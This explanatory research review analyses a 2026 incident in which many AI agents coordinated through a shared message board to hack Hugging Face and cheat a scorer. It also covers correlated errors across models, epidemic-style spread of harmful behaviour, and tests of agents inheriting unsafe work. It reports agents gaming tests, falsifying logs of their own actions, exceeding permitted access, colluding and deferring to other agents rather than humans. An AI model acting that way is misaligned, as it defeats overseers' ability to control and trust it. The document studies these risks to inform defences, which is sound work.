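An agent had to find the board before it could join the attack, and finding it was much less likely than joining afterwards. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) points out that most of the agents under test never found the board. "Tens of thousands" of agents presumably means at least 20,000, so at most 6% found it. If OpenAI launched 30,000, then 4% found the board and 58% of those joined the attack, which comes to 2.3% of all the agents. A sceptic could quote 2% and a proponent 90% for the same incident.

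The two chances also need different remedies. The chance of finding the board depended largely on the store, which engineers can redesign. The chance of joining depended more on the agents, which would still tend to join the next channel they found.

The agents on the board were not typical, so the 90% figure does not measure how likely a typical agent would be to join. Many had impossible tasks and found the board while looking for ways to cheat. Anderson made this point before the investigators published, and suggested that such agents may have been more open to influence because the board helped them justify what they were already doing.

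An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 5% of agents are keen to cheat and would join an attack 90% of the time, while the rest would join 5% of the time. If only the keen agents find the board, investigators will see 90% of its users join, even though only about 9% would join if every agent saw it. Both results are consistent with what happened in July.

An impossible task was not enough to lead an agent to the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the programs, at least 6,000 had impossible tasks, and at most a fifth of those can have been on the board. OpenAI selected the logs for the investigation by searching for signs of the board or of the intrusion, so they include no comparison group of agents that never found the board. An experimenter could avoid this selection bias by showing the board to a random sample of agents, including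 some with solvable tasks.

Agents on the board took up some harmful ideas more than others. They also shared a technique for falsifying the logs of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues counted at least 96 agents that used it, about 7% of those whose logs they had, and the uses they found were small tests. Uptake may have been low partly because trying the technique could end an agent's run. So even within one group of agents over a few days, the probability of adopting an idea varied with what the others were proposing and what could happen to an agent that went along.

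Very few agents resisted the attack. One called it malicious and stayed out, and another avoided actions that could have damaged Hugging Face's machines but kept attacking. A search of about 1,300 logs found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. When one agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher from a hijacked account, the agent that had found the way into Hugging Face vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. These counts also have the selection problem, because the agents most likely to object may never have looked for ways to cheat.

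### How it ended, and the board before it

The attack was already subsiding when Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents had stopped at once, including all eleven that the AI analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they think an outside process probably ended the runs, because no agent had mentioned a shared deadline and the agents came from batches with different start times. The attack had also produced little that would help deceive the scorer, so the agents still running had less reason to continue. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

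It is therefore unclear whether the agents would have stopped anyway or gone further if their coordinators had kept running. Nobody tried to contain the attack at its height, so the incident doesn't show whether people could have. The drop in activity also doesn't measure recovery time, because the agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an earlier message board in the shared store. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced the activity to agents using the store as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents' heavy use of the store knocked it offline on 4 July,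 and on 6 July OpenAI moved to a fresh copy, which erased all the messages.

OpenAI concedes that this board's existence and the significance of the messages "were not apparent to leaders" in charge of incident response. Anderson's claim that OpenAI cleared the board without detecting it is slightly too strong, given the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signs that the company missed or did not act on.

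OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. By 17:00 the next day, about 20 hours after the first of the logged runs began, agents were exchanging messages again by a different method. Some hours later, an agent that did not know about this channel started the main board. OpenAI notes that it had trained these agents while the first board existed. They may therefore have learned in training to look for one another. If so, deleting the messages would not have removed the habit. Alternatively, any capable agent that got stuck in the same situation might have the same idea. The July record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but training a model without such a board and giving it the same test might help to settle it.

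After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the main board and adopted the earlier agents' convention for signing messages. Agents can evidently pass on habits to others that never ran at the same time, if the messages survive.

### How far to trust the record

The investigators visited OpenAI's offices three times, totalling six days. OpenAI set the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the logs came from 7 July onwards. It agreed to seven questions, one of them at its own request. The questions did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later break-ins at OpenAI, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove any non-public information. Among other things, it withheld some numbers about the launches to protect its intellectual property,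 so the exposure is public only as "tens of thousands".

The data improved a lot over the three visits. The investigators first worked with about 285 logs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They tried to trace 15 messages about the attack and found the sender of only three. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 logs from a simpler search for any agent that had accessed the board. The investigators sampled 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that sent them, and attributed another six to agents in the set. This is an unusually good check on completeness, so the count of about 1,200 agents is fairly solid.

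The count of 700 attackers is less certain, because it relies on an AI model's classification of the logs. Many logs were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read), far more than three people could read in six days. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the work used an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI credits, and that the investigators warned that relying on AI could weaken their findings. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Greenblatt's main conclusion was that nobody has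 good ways to understand or oversee what swarms of agents are doing.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The investigators could not run the model because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access after the incident. This ruled out the most informative experiments, such as repeating the test with the board removed or with only solvable tasks.

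Critics objected to nearly all of these terms. Some said an investigation is not independent if the company being investigated can edit the text and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Others wanted the earlier and later break-ins included, or thought it reckless to have a participating model analyse the evidence. One argued the investigators should have withdrawn when they did not get the logs from the period when the coordination started.

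The investigators accept part of this criticism. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected how they drafted and edited the text and which redactions they agreed to. They stand by their substantive conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They took no payment apart from the free credits, and they describe OpenAI as forthcoming and the arrangement as a strong precedent. The critics' case seems strongest on causes and on the wider pattern, which the investigators had no permission to study. It casts less doubt on the basic counts, because the investigators had most of the raw data and could test how complete it was.

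### What the agents managed together

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One reason is that agents could pass work to one another. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

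Another reason is that some agents took risks for the rest. Normally an agent's run ends when it submits an answer, so it can't use what it learns from the scoring. Agents that had nearly used up their budgets ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, and left the results on the board for others. Some did so under pressure from agents acting as recruiters. One volunteer reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this deference comes partly from training agents to work under the direction of another agent.

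The coordination was often poor. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. The group never found a general way to deceive the scorer in the period studied, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Anderson also cites some evidence against a large advantage for groups. In results from Anthropic, coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. But that work is easy to divide up because agents can search separate pieces of code, while the July agents depended on each other's discoveries. The case that agents achieve more as a group is good but not proven, since nobody has given one agent the same task and the same total budget.

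The 700 attackers read the same board and mostly ran on the same model, so they count as one incident. One incident does not give a usable rate when the denominator is unpublished.

The remaining 5% or so of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to the research model. The tendency to join was therefore not limited to one unreleased prototype. But both models came from OpenAI, so the incident can't show whether agents from another developer would have joined.

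The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. OpenAI says the guardrails in its products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. That is plausible, because the agents made little effort to hide from people and wrote openly about what they were doing. The July runs did not test whether those guardrails would also have stopped 700 agents in time.

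## How often different agents make the same mistake

Whether another developer's agents would have joined the July attack depends largely on how correlated different agents' errors are. Researchers have measured this correlation many times for models answering test questions, but hardly at all for agents taking actions.

### Why correlation matters more than the average

Suppose a thousand hospitals each use a purchasing agent that makes a serious mistake on 1% of days. On average ten agents fail per day, whether or not their errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the daily number is usually near ten and goes above 20 on fewer than one day in 500, so wholesalers can plan for it. If the errors are perfectly correlated, all thousand hospitals order the wrong thing on about one day in 100, and none do on the other days. Testing one agent at a time would give the same 1% error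 rate in both cases.

The same correction that applies to batches of negotiations gives the effective number of independent agents:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of agents and r is the average correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents always fail together. The formula comes from the variance of the share of agents that fail. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out this variance. For independent agents that each fail with probability p, it is p(1 − p)/n. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the share that fails varies as much as it would in a smaller group of independent agents.

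With 1,000 agents and an r of 0.1, the effective number is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) = 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. A million such agents would also count as about 10, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

Correlated failures are most harmful where agents are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. Suppose three agents have to approve every order, and each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail on one order in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose a tenth of each agent's failures come from a common cause, such as a flaw in a model they all run on. All three then fail on about one order in a thousand. Halving every agent's failure rate, with a tenth still shared, would only reduce this to about one in 2,000. Reducing the shared part from a tenth of failures to a hundredth would reduce it to about one in 10,000, even if each agent still failed 1% of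 the time.

In this example, r is about 0.1 and the effective number of agents falls only from 3 to 2.5, even though joint failure becomes a thousand times more likely. The effective number is therefore a poor guide to the rare days when everything fails, though it describes ordinary variation well.

Even r doesn't determine how bad those days are. If a common flaw disables all thousand hospital agents on one day in a thousand, and they otherwise fail independently, r is about 0.1. If instead every agent has a 10% chance of failing on one day in ten and never fails on the others, r is nearly the same, but about 100 agents fail on a bad day, and almost never all thousand. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe requires knowing both r and how many agents fail on the worst days.

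### What panels of models are worth

The best data on r comes from panels of models that vote on the same questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer from 100 people counted as correct for each of the 1,000 items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

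Models' errors can be correlated even if the models share no flaw, because some questions are harder for everyone. Kohli tested this by shuffling each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar extent. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty as measured by human disagreement explains only a little of the correlation. Questions that are easy for people but hard for models could still explain more of it.

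Other panels give similar results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found error correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 among three models from different developers that settled prediction-market questions. The number of independent votes depends on how it is defined. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were worth about two votes when it counted each answer only as right or wrong, but between 2.3 and 6.5 when it compared the models' full range of answers with people's.

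Agents built on different models share fewer mistakes, but their errors are still correlated. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Repeated runs of one model had a median correlation of 1.00, compared with about 0.6 for openly available models from different families. These are correlations between the models' underlying leanings, which are higher than those between the errors themselves, so they don't belong in the formula above. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44 and pairs from different companies 0.39. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the closest at 0.60.

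Shared mistakes weaken one standard safeguard, running monitors on a different model from the agents. Anderson's advice to do this still looks right, since copies are the worst case, but a monitor from another company will share many of the agents' weaknesses and may also judge the resulting mistakes leniently. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the graded models' accuracy.

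### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

Agents that fail on the same occasions can still make different mistakes, and then the harm may partly cancel out. A thousand trading agents that misread the news do much less damage if half of them buy and half sell than if they all sell.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using existing answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

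On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the average pair of models gave the same wrong answer to 42% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 12.7% if models picked among the wrong options at random. On Helm, the figures were 60% and 33%. The chance levels differ because most questions on the first leaderboard have ten options and those on Helm have four. Neither 42% nor 60% can serve as r in the formula, because they leave out how often both models are wrong.

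More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In the researchers' regression for Helm, this agreement was about 13.5 percentage points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, accuracy added about 5 points, less than a shared company (6.6) or a shared base architecture (7.6). Models from different companies can also be very similar. One from Google and one from the firm Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

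Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band, which rules out the explanation that strong models are alike because one company built them. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend either.

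If the trend continues, better agents may not make joint failures much rarer. As an invented example, suppose each agent's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, but the fraction of failures that all agents share grows from a tenth to a half. Each agent is then five times as reliable, but all of them still fail together once in a thousand occasions. Both studies used models that are now old, so it is unclear how far today's agents have moved in this direction.

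### Tempting wrong answers

Raw agreement can make two models look more closely related than they are, because some wrong answers are especially plausible. Imagine a question with nine wrong options, where models that answer incorrectly pick one particular option 70% of the time and the other eight equally often. Two unrelated models would then give the same answer about half the time when both were wrong (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, plus about 0.01 for the other options). If they picked wrong options at random, they would agree one time in nine. Kim's figure of 42% could therefore, in principle, arise without any two models being unusually alike.

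There is some evidence that plausible wrong answers lead models to the same mistakes. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies between proverbs, the wrong options closest in meaning to the right one attracted the most errors in Arabic, and more capable models showed this pattern more strongly. This may partly explain why more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. Strong models rule out the implausible options, so when they fail, they tend to choose the same plausible one.

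Models can appear to share a mistake when the test question itself is flawed. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models' answers to a test of over 12,000 questions and found seven questions on which at least 36 models chose the same option that was marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such flawed questions are rare, but they are concentrated among the cases of near-total agreement, which look the most alarming.

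Models may also share a preference for certain answer letters. After accounting for overall skill, Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, traced the largest common pattern in the errors of 24 models to such a preference. But the pattern depended on one small model, so this preference may not explain much in general.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026), an audit of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions, tested whether models make the same mistakes because they favour certain answer letters. On questions that both models got wrong, GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as the three Claude models 67%, 71% and 50% of the time. Reshuffling each model's own wrong answers, which preserves its letter preferences, gave 31%, 38% and 27%. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give about 33%,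 so letter preferences explain almost none of the agreement here. However, each pair of models had only 12 to 15 questions that both got wrong, the third difference could be chance, and some of the questions seem to be flawed. The reshuffling also doesn't account for wrong options whose content is tempting.

### A measure that allows for temptation

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate how tempting the wrong answers are from the behaviour of other models. They tested 38 models, which make 703 pairs, on ten benchmarks. Their measure works as follows:

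1. Each model answers every question five times. Combining the answers of two models gives up to 25 pairings per question.
2. They drop the pairings in which both answers are right. The observed rate is the share of the remaining pairings in which both models give the same wrong answer.
3. They take the wrong answers of the other 36 models and calculate how often two answers to the same question match. The average, h, shows how strongly wrong answers attract models in general.
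4. They calculate the rate to expect from two unrelated models. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, the expected rate is h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂). The fraction is the chance that both are wrong, given that at least one is.
5. The corrected score is (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). A score of 0 means no more shared failure than expected, and 1 is the maximum.

Suppose two models are each wrong on 40% of questions, and h, the chance that their answers match when both are wrong, is 0.6. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.16 / 0.64 = 25% of the questions that at least one gets wrong. The expected rate of shared mistakes on those questions is therefore 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. If the observed rate is 0.32, the score is (0.32 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.20. Assuming that models choose at random among three wrong options would replace h with one third and raise the score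 to 0.26.

The correction is incomplete because step 4 uses each model's overall error rate. If some questions are hard for every model, two unrelated models will both fail on them, and this raises their score.

The researchers then looked for a way to predict which pairs of models share fewer failures. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how much more two models' texts shrank when compressed together rather than separately. Texts with the same patterns compress better together. To find how much of this came only from using the same characters equally often, the researchers scrambled the order of the characters and compressed the texts again. They removed that part, and the remainder measures how differently two models put text together.

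Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer failures. The average score fell from 0.167 for the most similar group of pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the texts, taken alone, predicted almost none of the variation in shared failure (the corresponding averages were 0.141 and 0.139). After allowing for accuracy and meaning, the rank correlation between difference and shared failure averaged −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten benchmarks.

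A correlation of that size leaves most of the variation unexplained, and nobody has yet shown that a group of models chosen this way fails together less often. Still, the test is easy to run, needs no access to a model's inner workings, and seems more informative than counting the companies that made the models.

| Measure | Counts failing on the same questions | Counts giving the same wrong answer | Allows for tempting answers |
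|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Yes | No | No |
| Kim and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Goel and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ding | No | Yes | Only for favourite letters |
| Tieman and Markou | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The raw rate of joint failure is a better guide to total risk than the corrected score. If a fraudster's message is persuasive enough to fool every model, the harm is just as great as if the models had been related. The corrected score is more useful to an engineer deciding which models to combine, because it removes what all models have in common.

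### From answers to actions

Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest. When 20 firms used a variety of models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants independently. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably a poor fit, so not all of the gap is due to error.

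Experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggest that agents still behave alike when they have far more freedom than a model choosing among four options. In one, 30 agents on the same model started at the same time and had to build a computer game together. Each could create a branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) and name it freely. Eighteen chose "mvp-game-loop", so at least 35% of all possible pairs of agents chose the same name. In other experiments, several agents gave their first short story the same title, and over half of a group asked to create "something impressive" built one of two kinds of program. Agents playing a repeated game of trust all betrayed each other at the same moment and lost much of their reward as a result.

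The clearest failure involved a limited-capacity queue for computing jobs. The agents had no other way to coordinate and wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Repeating a request is reasonable for one agent, so testing a single agent would probably have revealed no problem.

The 2.4 million figure counts requests, so it is little help in working out how many agents behaved this way. Ten such programs, each sending 30 requests a second, would reach that total in a little over two hours. Similarity alone can't explain the flood, because each agent was responding to congestion that the others had caused. None of these examples has a comparison group of people or of mixed models, so they don't provide a value for r.

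Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to behave in more varied ways, because they will have different backgrounds and therefore different contexts, and presumably won't all be Claudes. It still expects many agents facing the same situation to act much more alike than people would.

How much a varied context helps probably depends on what varies. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) describes groups of four agents that could not communicate and were each supposed to take part in something with a probability of one third. In one version, the only difference between the agents was a number from 1 to 4. With one of the models tested, agent 1 took part in 92% of groups, agent 2 in 2%, agent 3 in all of them and agent 4 in 34%. Even this trivial difference made the agents in a group act differently, but every agent numbered 3 made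 the same choice. Thousands of deployed agents could likewise have different contexts and still fall into a few large blocs that act alike.

Interaction could also make agents more alike than they appear in tests of separate models. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that interaction led to correlated errors and converging preferences. The July agents' shared false belief about the scorer may be an example.

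### The missing measurement

Nobody has published the correlation of harmful actions among deployed agents from different developers, measured under stress and weighted by market share. Each of these details could change the result a great deal.

Harmful actions may not follow the same pattern as wrong answers. Models get exam questions wrong mostly because they lack knowledge or reason badly, whereas an agent may do harm because it pursues its task too hard or obeys the wrong message. Developers train against these behaviors in different ways, which might make harmful actions less correlated than exam errors. But if they all train against the same well-known dangers, their agents could all be unprepared for the same lesser-known ones. Deployed agents also have instructions, memory and tools that a bare model lacks, and Tieman and Markou propose testing records of actions and tool use next.

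The correlation between two models can change with conditions. Li and Hai found that it could differ between cases the models should approve and cases they should reject. A value of r measured on routine purchases may therefore be a poor guide to how often agents would fail together during shortages, a cyberattack or a market crash, when a joint failure would do the most damage.

Market share matters because leaderboards count every model once and never pair a model with itself. In use, two copies of a popular model may be the most common pairing. Suppose three models have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market. Two agents picked at random then run on the same model 38% of the time. If r is 0.8 for agents on the same model and 0.3 for agents on different ones, the average weighted by market share is about 0.49, while an estimate from a leaderboard would be 0.3. Varied contexts would lower the real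 figure, and we can't tell which effect is larger without measuring.

Researchers could gather much of this evidence in an experiment that puts agents from several developers through the same stressful situations, with instructions and tools copied from real use. The main obstacle is that serious failures are rare. Suppose two agents each do harm in 1% of situations. In 1,000 situations, they would both do harm 0.1 times on average if their failures were independent, and about once if their failures had a correlation of 0.1. A tester could easily see no joint failures in either case. In 10,000 situations, the averages would be 1 and about 11, which are much easier to tell apart. Harder situations would produce more failures, so researchers would need fewer runs, but they would then have to show that agents meet such situations in real use.

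## How a fault passes from one agent to the next

Agents whose errors are barely correlated can still fail together if one passes its fault to the others. In September 2026, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent adapted the mathematics of epidemics to this kind of spread. They wanted to explain how large numbers of agents could end up doing harm even though they rarely start anything harmful themselves.

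### The epidemic model

The model tracks sessions, each of which is one agent's work on one task, together with everything the agent has read and done so far. A session is clean if the agent has received nothing harmful. It becomes exposed when the agent reads a harmful plan or message, and affected when the agent acts on the plan or sends it on. It recovers when it returns to normal, either because the agent corrects itself or because someone isolates or resets the session, but it can catch the fault again. These changes happen in the text the agent is working from, while the underlying AI model stays the same, so two copies of one AI model can be in different states at once.

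A session can also become affected without any contact, and Wu and colleagues treat the rate of these first faults separately from the rate of spread. If each decision independently has a one-in-a-million chance of starting something harmful, a group that makes a million decisions has a 63% chance of at least one first fault. This probability does not measure how many other agents will then be affected.

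Spread depends on the reproduction number:

R = contacts × adoption probability

Contacts are the unaffected agents that an affected agent exposes before it recovers. An agent that exposes two others an hour and stays affected for three hours makes six contacts. If each contact has a 10% chance of acting on the plan, R, the expected number that act on it, is 0.6. Earlier recovery would lower R because the agent would make fewer contacts.

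When R is below 1, one first fault leads on average to R further affected agents, those lead to R² more, and so on. The expected size of the cascade, counting the first agent, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

The average cascade has two agents if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. Small changes in R matter a lot when R is near 1. Lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the average cascade, from ten agents to five.

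Individual cascades vary widely around these averages. Suppose the number of agents that each affected agent affects in turn follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent chance events. Then about 41% of cascades never get past the first agent when R is 0.9, compared with 61% when R is 0.5. A fault is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to stop at the first agent if R is 0.5 as if it is 0.9, so seeing one stop there is weak evidence for the lower value.

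When R is above 1, the sum grows without limit and the formula no longer applies. With an R of 1.5, the tenth round of spread affects about 58 agents on average, and the cascade can keep growing until clean agents run out or something stops it. A large cascade still isn't certain. If every affected agent contacts exactly three others, and each of those has a 50% chance of adopting the plan, R is 1.5 but about 24% of cascades die out on their own.

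Reducing spread can prevent more faults than reducing first faults. Suppose the hospitals' purchasing agents have ten first faults a month and an R of 0.9, so about 100 agents are affected each month. Halving first faults would cut this to about 50, but lowering R to 0.5 would cut it to about 20. If R were above 1, reducing first faults would mostly delay a large cascade. Tests of single agents on ordinary tasks measure only first faults, so a developer's agents could do very well on them and still spread faults easily as a group.

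Groups that mix several models need a more careful calculation, because a fault may pass easily in one direction and rarely in the other. Suppose each affected A agent affects an average of three B agents, each affected B agent affects an average of 0.2 A agents, and neither type affects its own. Over two rounds, one affected A agent leads to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 new affected A agents. R for the whole group is the square root of that, about 0.77, so cascades die out even though each affected A agent affects three B agents.

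### The Tencent experiment

Wu and colleagues then measured how readily agents continue harmful work that another agent has started. They wrote 20 scenarios, including customer refunds, medical data and the shutdown of an AI model, and ran agents through each one in an isolated simulation. Each scenario had three versions: an ordinary task, a direct request to do something harmful, and the same harmful goal inherited from another agent whose unsafe work was already under way. They counted harm only if a log outside the agents' control showed that the agent being tested had carried out the prohibited action itself.

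The four main results are for model routes, meaning a model as a particular provider serves it.

| Model route | Harm on ordinary tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after inheriting unsafe work | Increase over the direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
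| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

The evidence of an increase is stronger for DeepSeek than for Qwen. DeepSeek did harm in nine scenarios where it had resisted the direct request, and the reverse never happened. Chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about once in 250 tries. Qwen changed from safe to harmful in two scenarios and from harmful to safe in one, which is no evidence of a difference. It already obeyed most direct requests, so it had little room to get worse. Two other routes, which received the unsafe work in a different format, also did more harm after inheriting it.

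This is good evidence that an agent's refusal of harmful requests is a poor predictor of what it will do when it takes over someone else's unsafe work. It also suggests that making an agent recheck its authority whenever it resumes a task is a practical remedy.

The figures of 40 to 95% are at best a rough proxy for an adoption probability, not values of R. Every agent in the test received the unsafe work, whereas in real use many agents would never encounter it. The work was synthetic and came from a single modified model, and nobody knows how closely it resembles what agents would leave behind after a natural failure. The researchers did not test whether an affected agent would pass the plan on, and they did not measure how many contacts an agent makes or how soon it recovers.

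They also ran each condition only once per scenario. The 40% for GLM-5.3 Flash is eight out of 20 scenarios. If the 20 were a random sample of real situations, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%. If each affected agent had three contacts, R would be between about 0.6 and 1.9. So even if the number of contacts were known, the experiment could not show whether cascades grow or die out.

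A run without harm doesn't show that an agent has recovered. In 60 additional runs, DeepSeek agents inherited only part of the unsafe work. They did no harm, but they never completed the task safely. Twenty-two runs ran out of time and 38 ended without a clear outcome. An agent that stalls might still do harm later or pass the unsafe plan to another agent.

### The same agents with more contacts

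The same adoption probability can give an R above or below 1, depending on how many other agents each agent exposes after adopting a plan. These examples assume that the 40% figure is accurate and that the number of agents exposed stays the same throughout the cascade. If each agent exposes one other, R is 0.4 and the average cascade has fewer than two agents. If each exposes two, R is 0.8 and the average is five. If each exposes three, R is 1.2 and the cascade can grow until it runs out of agents.

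Much lower adoption can still be dangerous if enough agents read the same channel. If 2% of agents would act on a harmful message, a message that reaches 20 agents gives an R of 0.4, and one that reaches 100 gives an R of 2. An operator could therefore make a safe group unsafe by adding a shared message board, without changing the agents.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, apply this reasoning to published success rates for attacks that plant instructions in what an agent reads. They conclude that a channel with ten readers is enough for one compromised agent to start an outbreak, even when the agents run on the advanced model that best resisted such attacks in one security test. With ten contacts, R is above 1 whenever each reader has more than a 10% chance of following the instruction and passing it on to ten more. An attacker might be able to make agents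 pass the instruction on, but an accidental fault often wouldn't spread this way, because an agent that picks up a bad shortcut has no particular reason to tell ten others.

The number of contacts depends partly on connections that nobody intended. Wu and colleagues examined 14 set-ups for testing agents, drawn from 15 public code repositories, to see whether supposedly separate runs could reach one another. In one set-up with default settings, they left three fresh markers in one run's environment and read them from another's. The same kind of attempt failed in a set-up that gave each run its own network. In some tests, runs shared accounts or websites that any of them could write to, which could link runs that took place at different times. One scoring system let a later attempt overwrite the results of an earlier one.

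The Tencent team supplied the address for the successful transfer themselves and involved no AI model in it. The audit therefore shows that such paths exist, but not how often agents would find or use them. OpenAI's agents did find one in July. Researchers still need to measure contacts and adoption in the same system, because multiplying the adoption rate from one experiment by the connections found in another would give a number that describes neither.

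### Evidence that harmful ideas spread poorly

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), written with Anthropic's fellowship programme, provides the best evidence for weak spread. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads an agent that adopts it to pass it on. The researchers used an automated search to make mind viruses as contagious as they could, so the cases in which the viruses still failed to spread are informative.

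In one set-up, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One agent held a particular idea from the start and could only send messages. The ideas tested ranged from the welfare of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. An agent counted as affected only if, by the end, it clearly advocated the idea in the notes it kept for itself. Harmless ideas spread among agents running on most of the models. The AI-supremacy idea spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

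Much of this spread came directly from the first agent. When it could message only one teammate, who had to pass the idea on to the rest, few agents adopted it. A result such as "four of five teammates adopted the idea" can therefore look as if the idea passed from agent to agent when one persistent agent persuaded all four. The idea stops spreading if none of those four persuades anyone else.

The other set-up tested chains directly. Two agents met, exchanged messages for a few turns, and then lost their working memory except for what they had saved in files. Each newly affected agent then met unaffected agents, and the chain continued for up to ten steps. Besides the ideas, the researchers tested messages that asked for a specific action, from saving a small advertisement to deleting a user's files. They concentrated on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, partly because those models were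 relatively susceptible.

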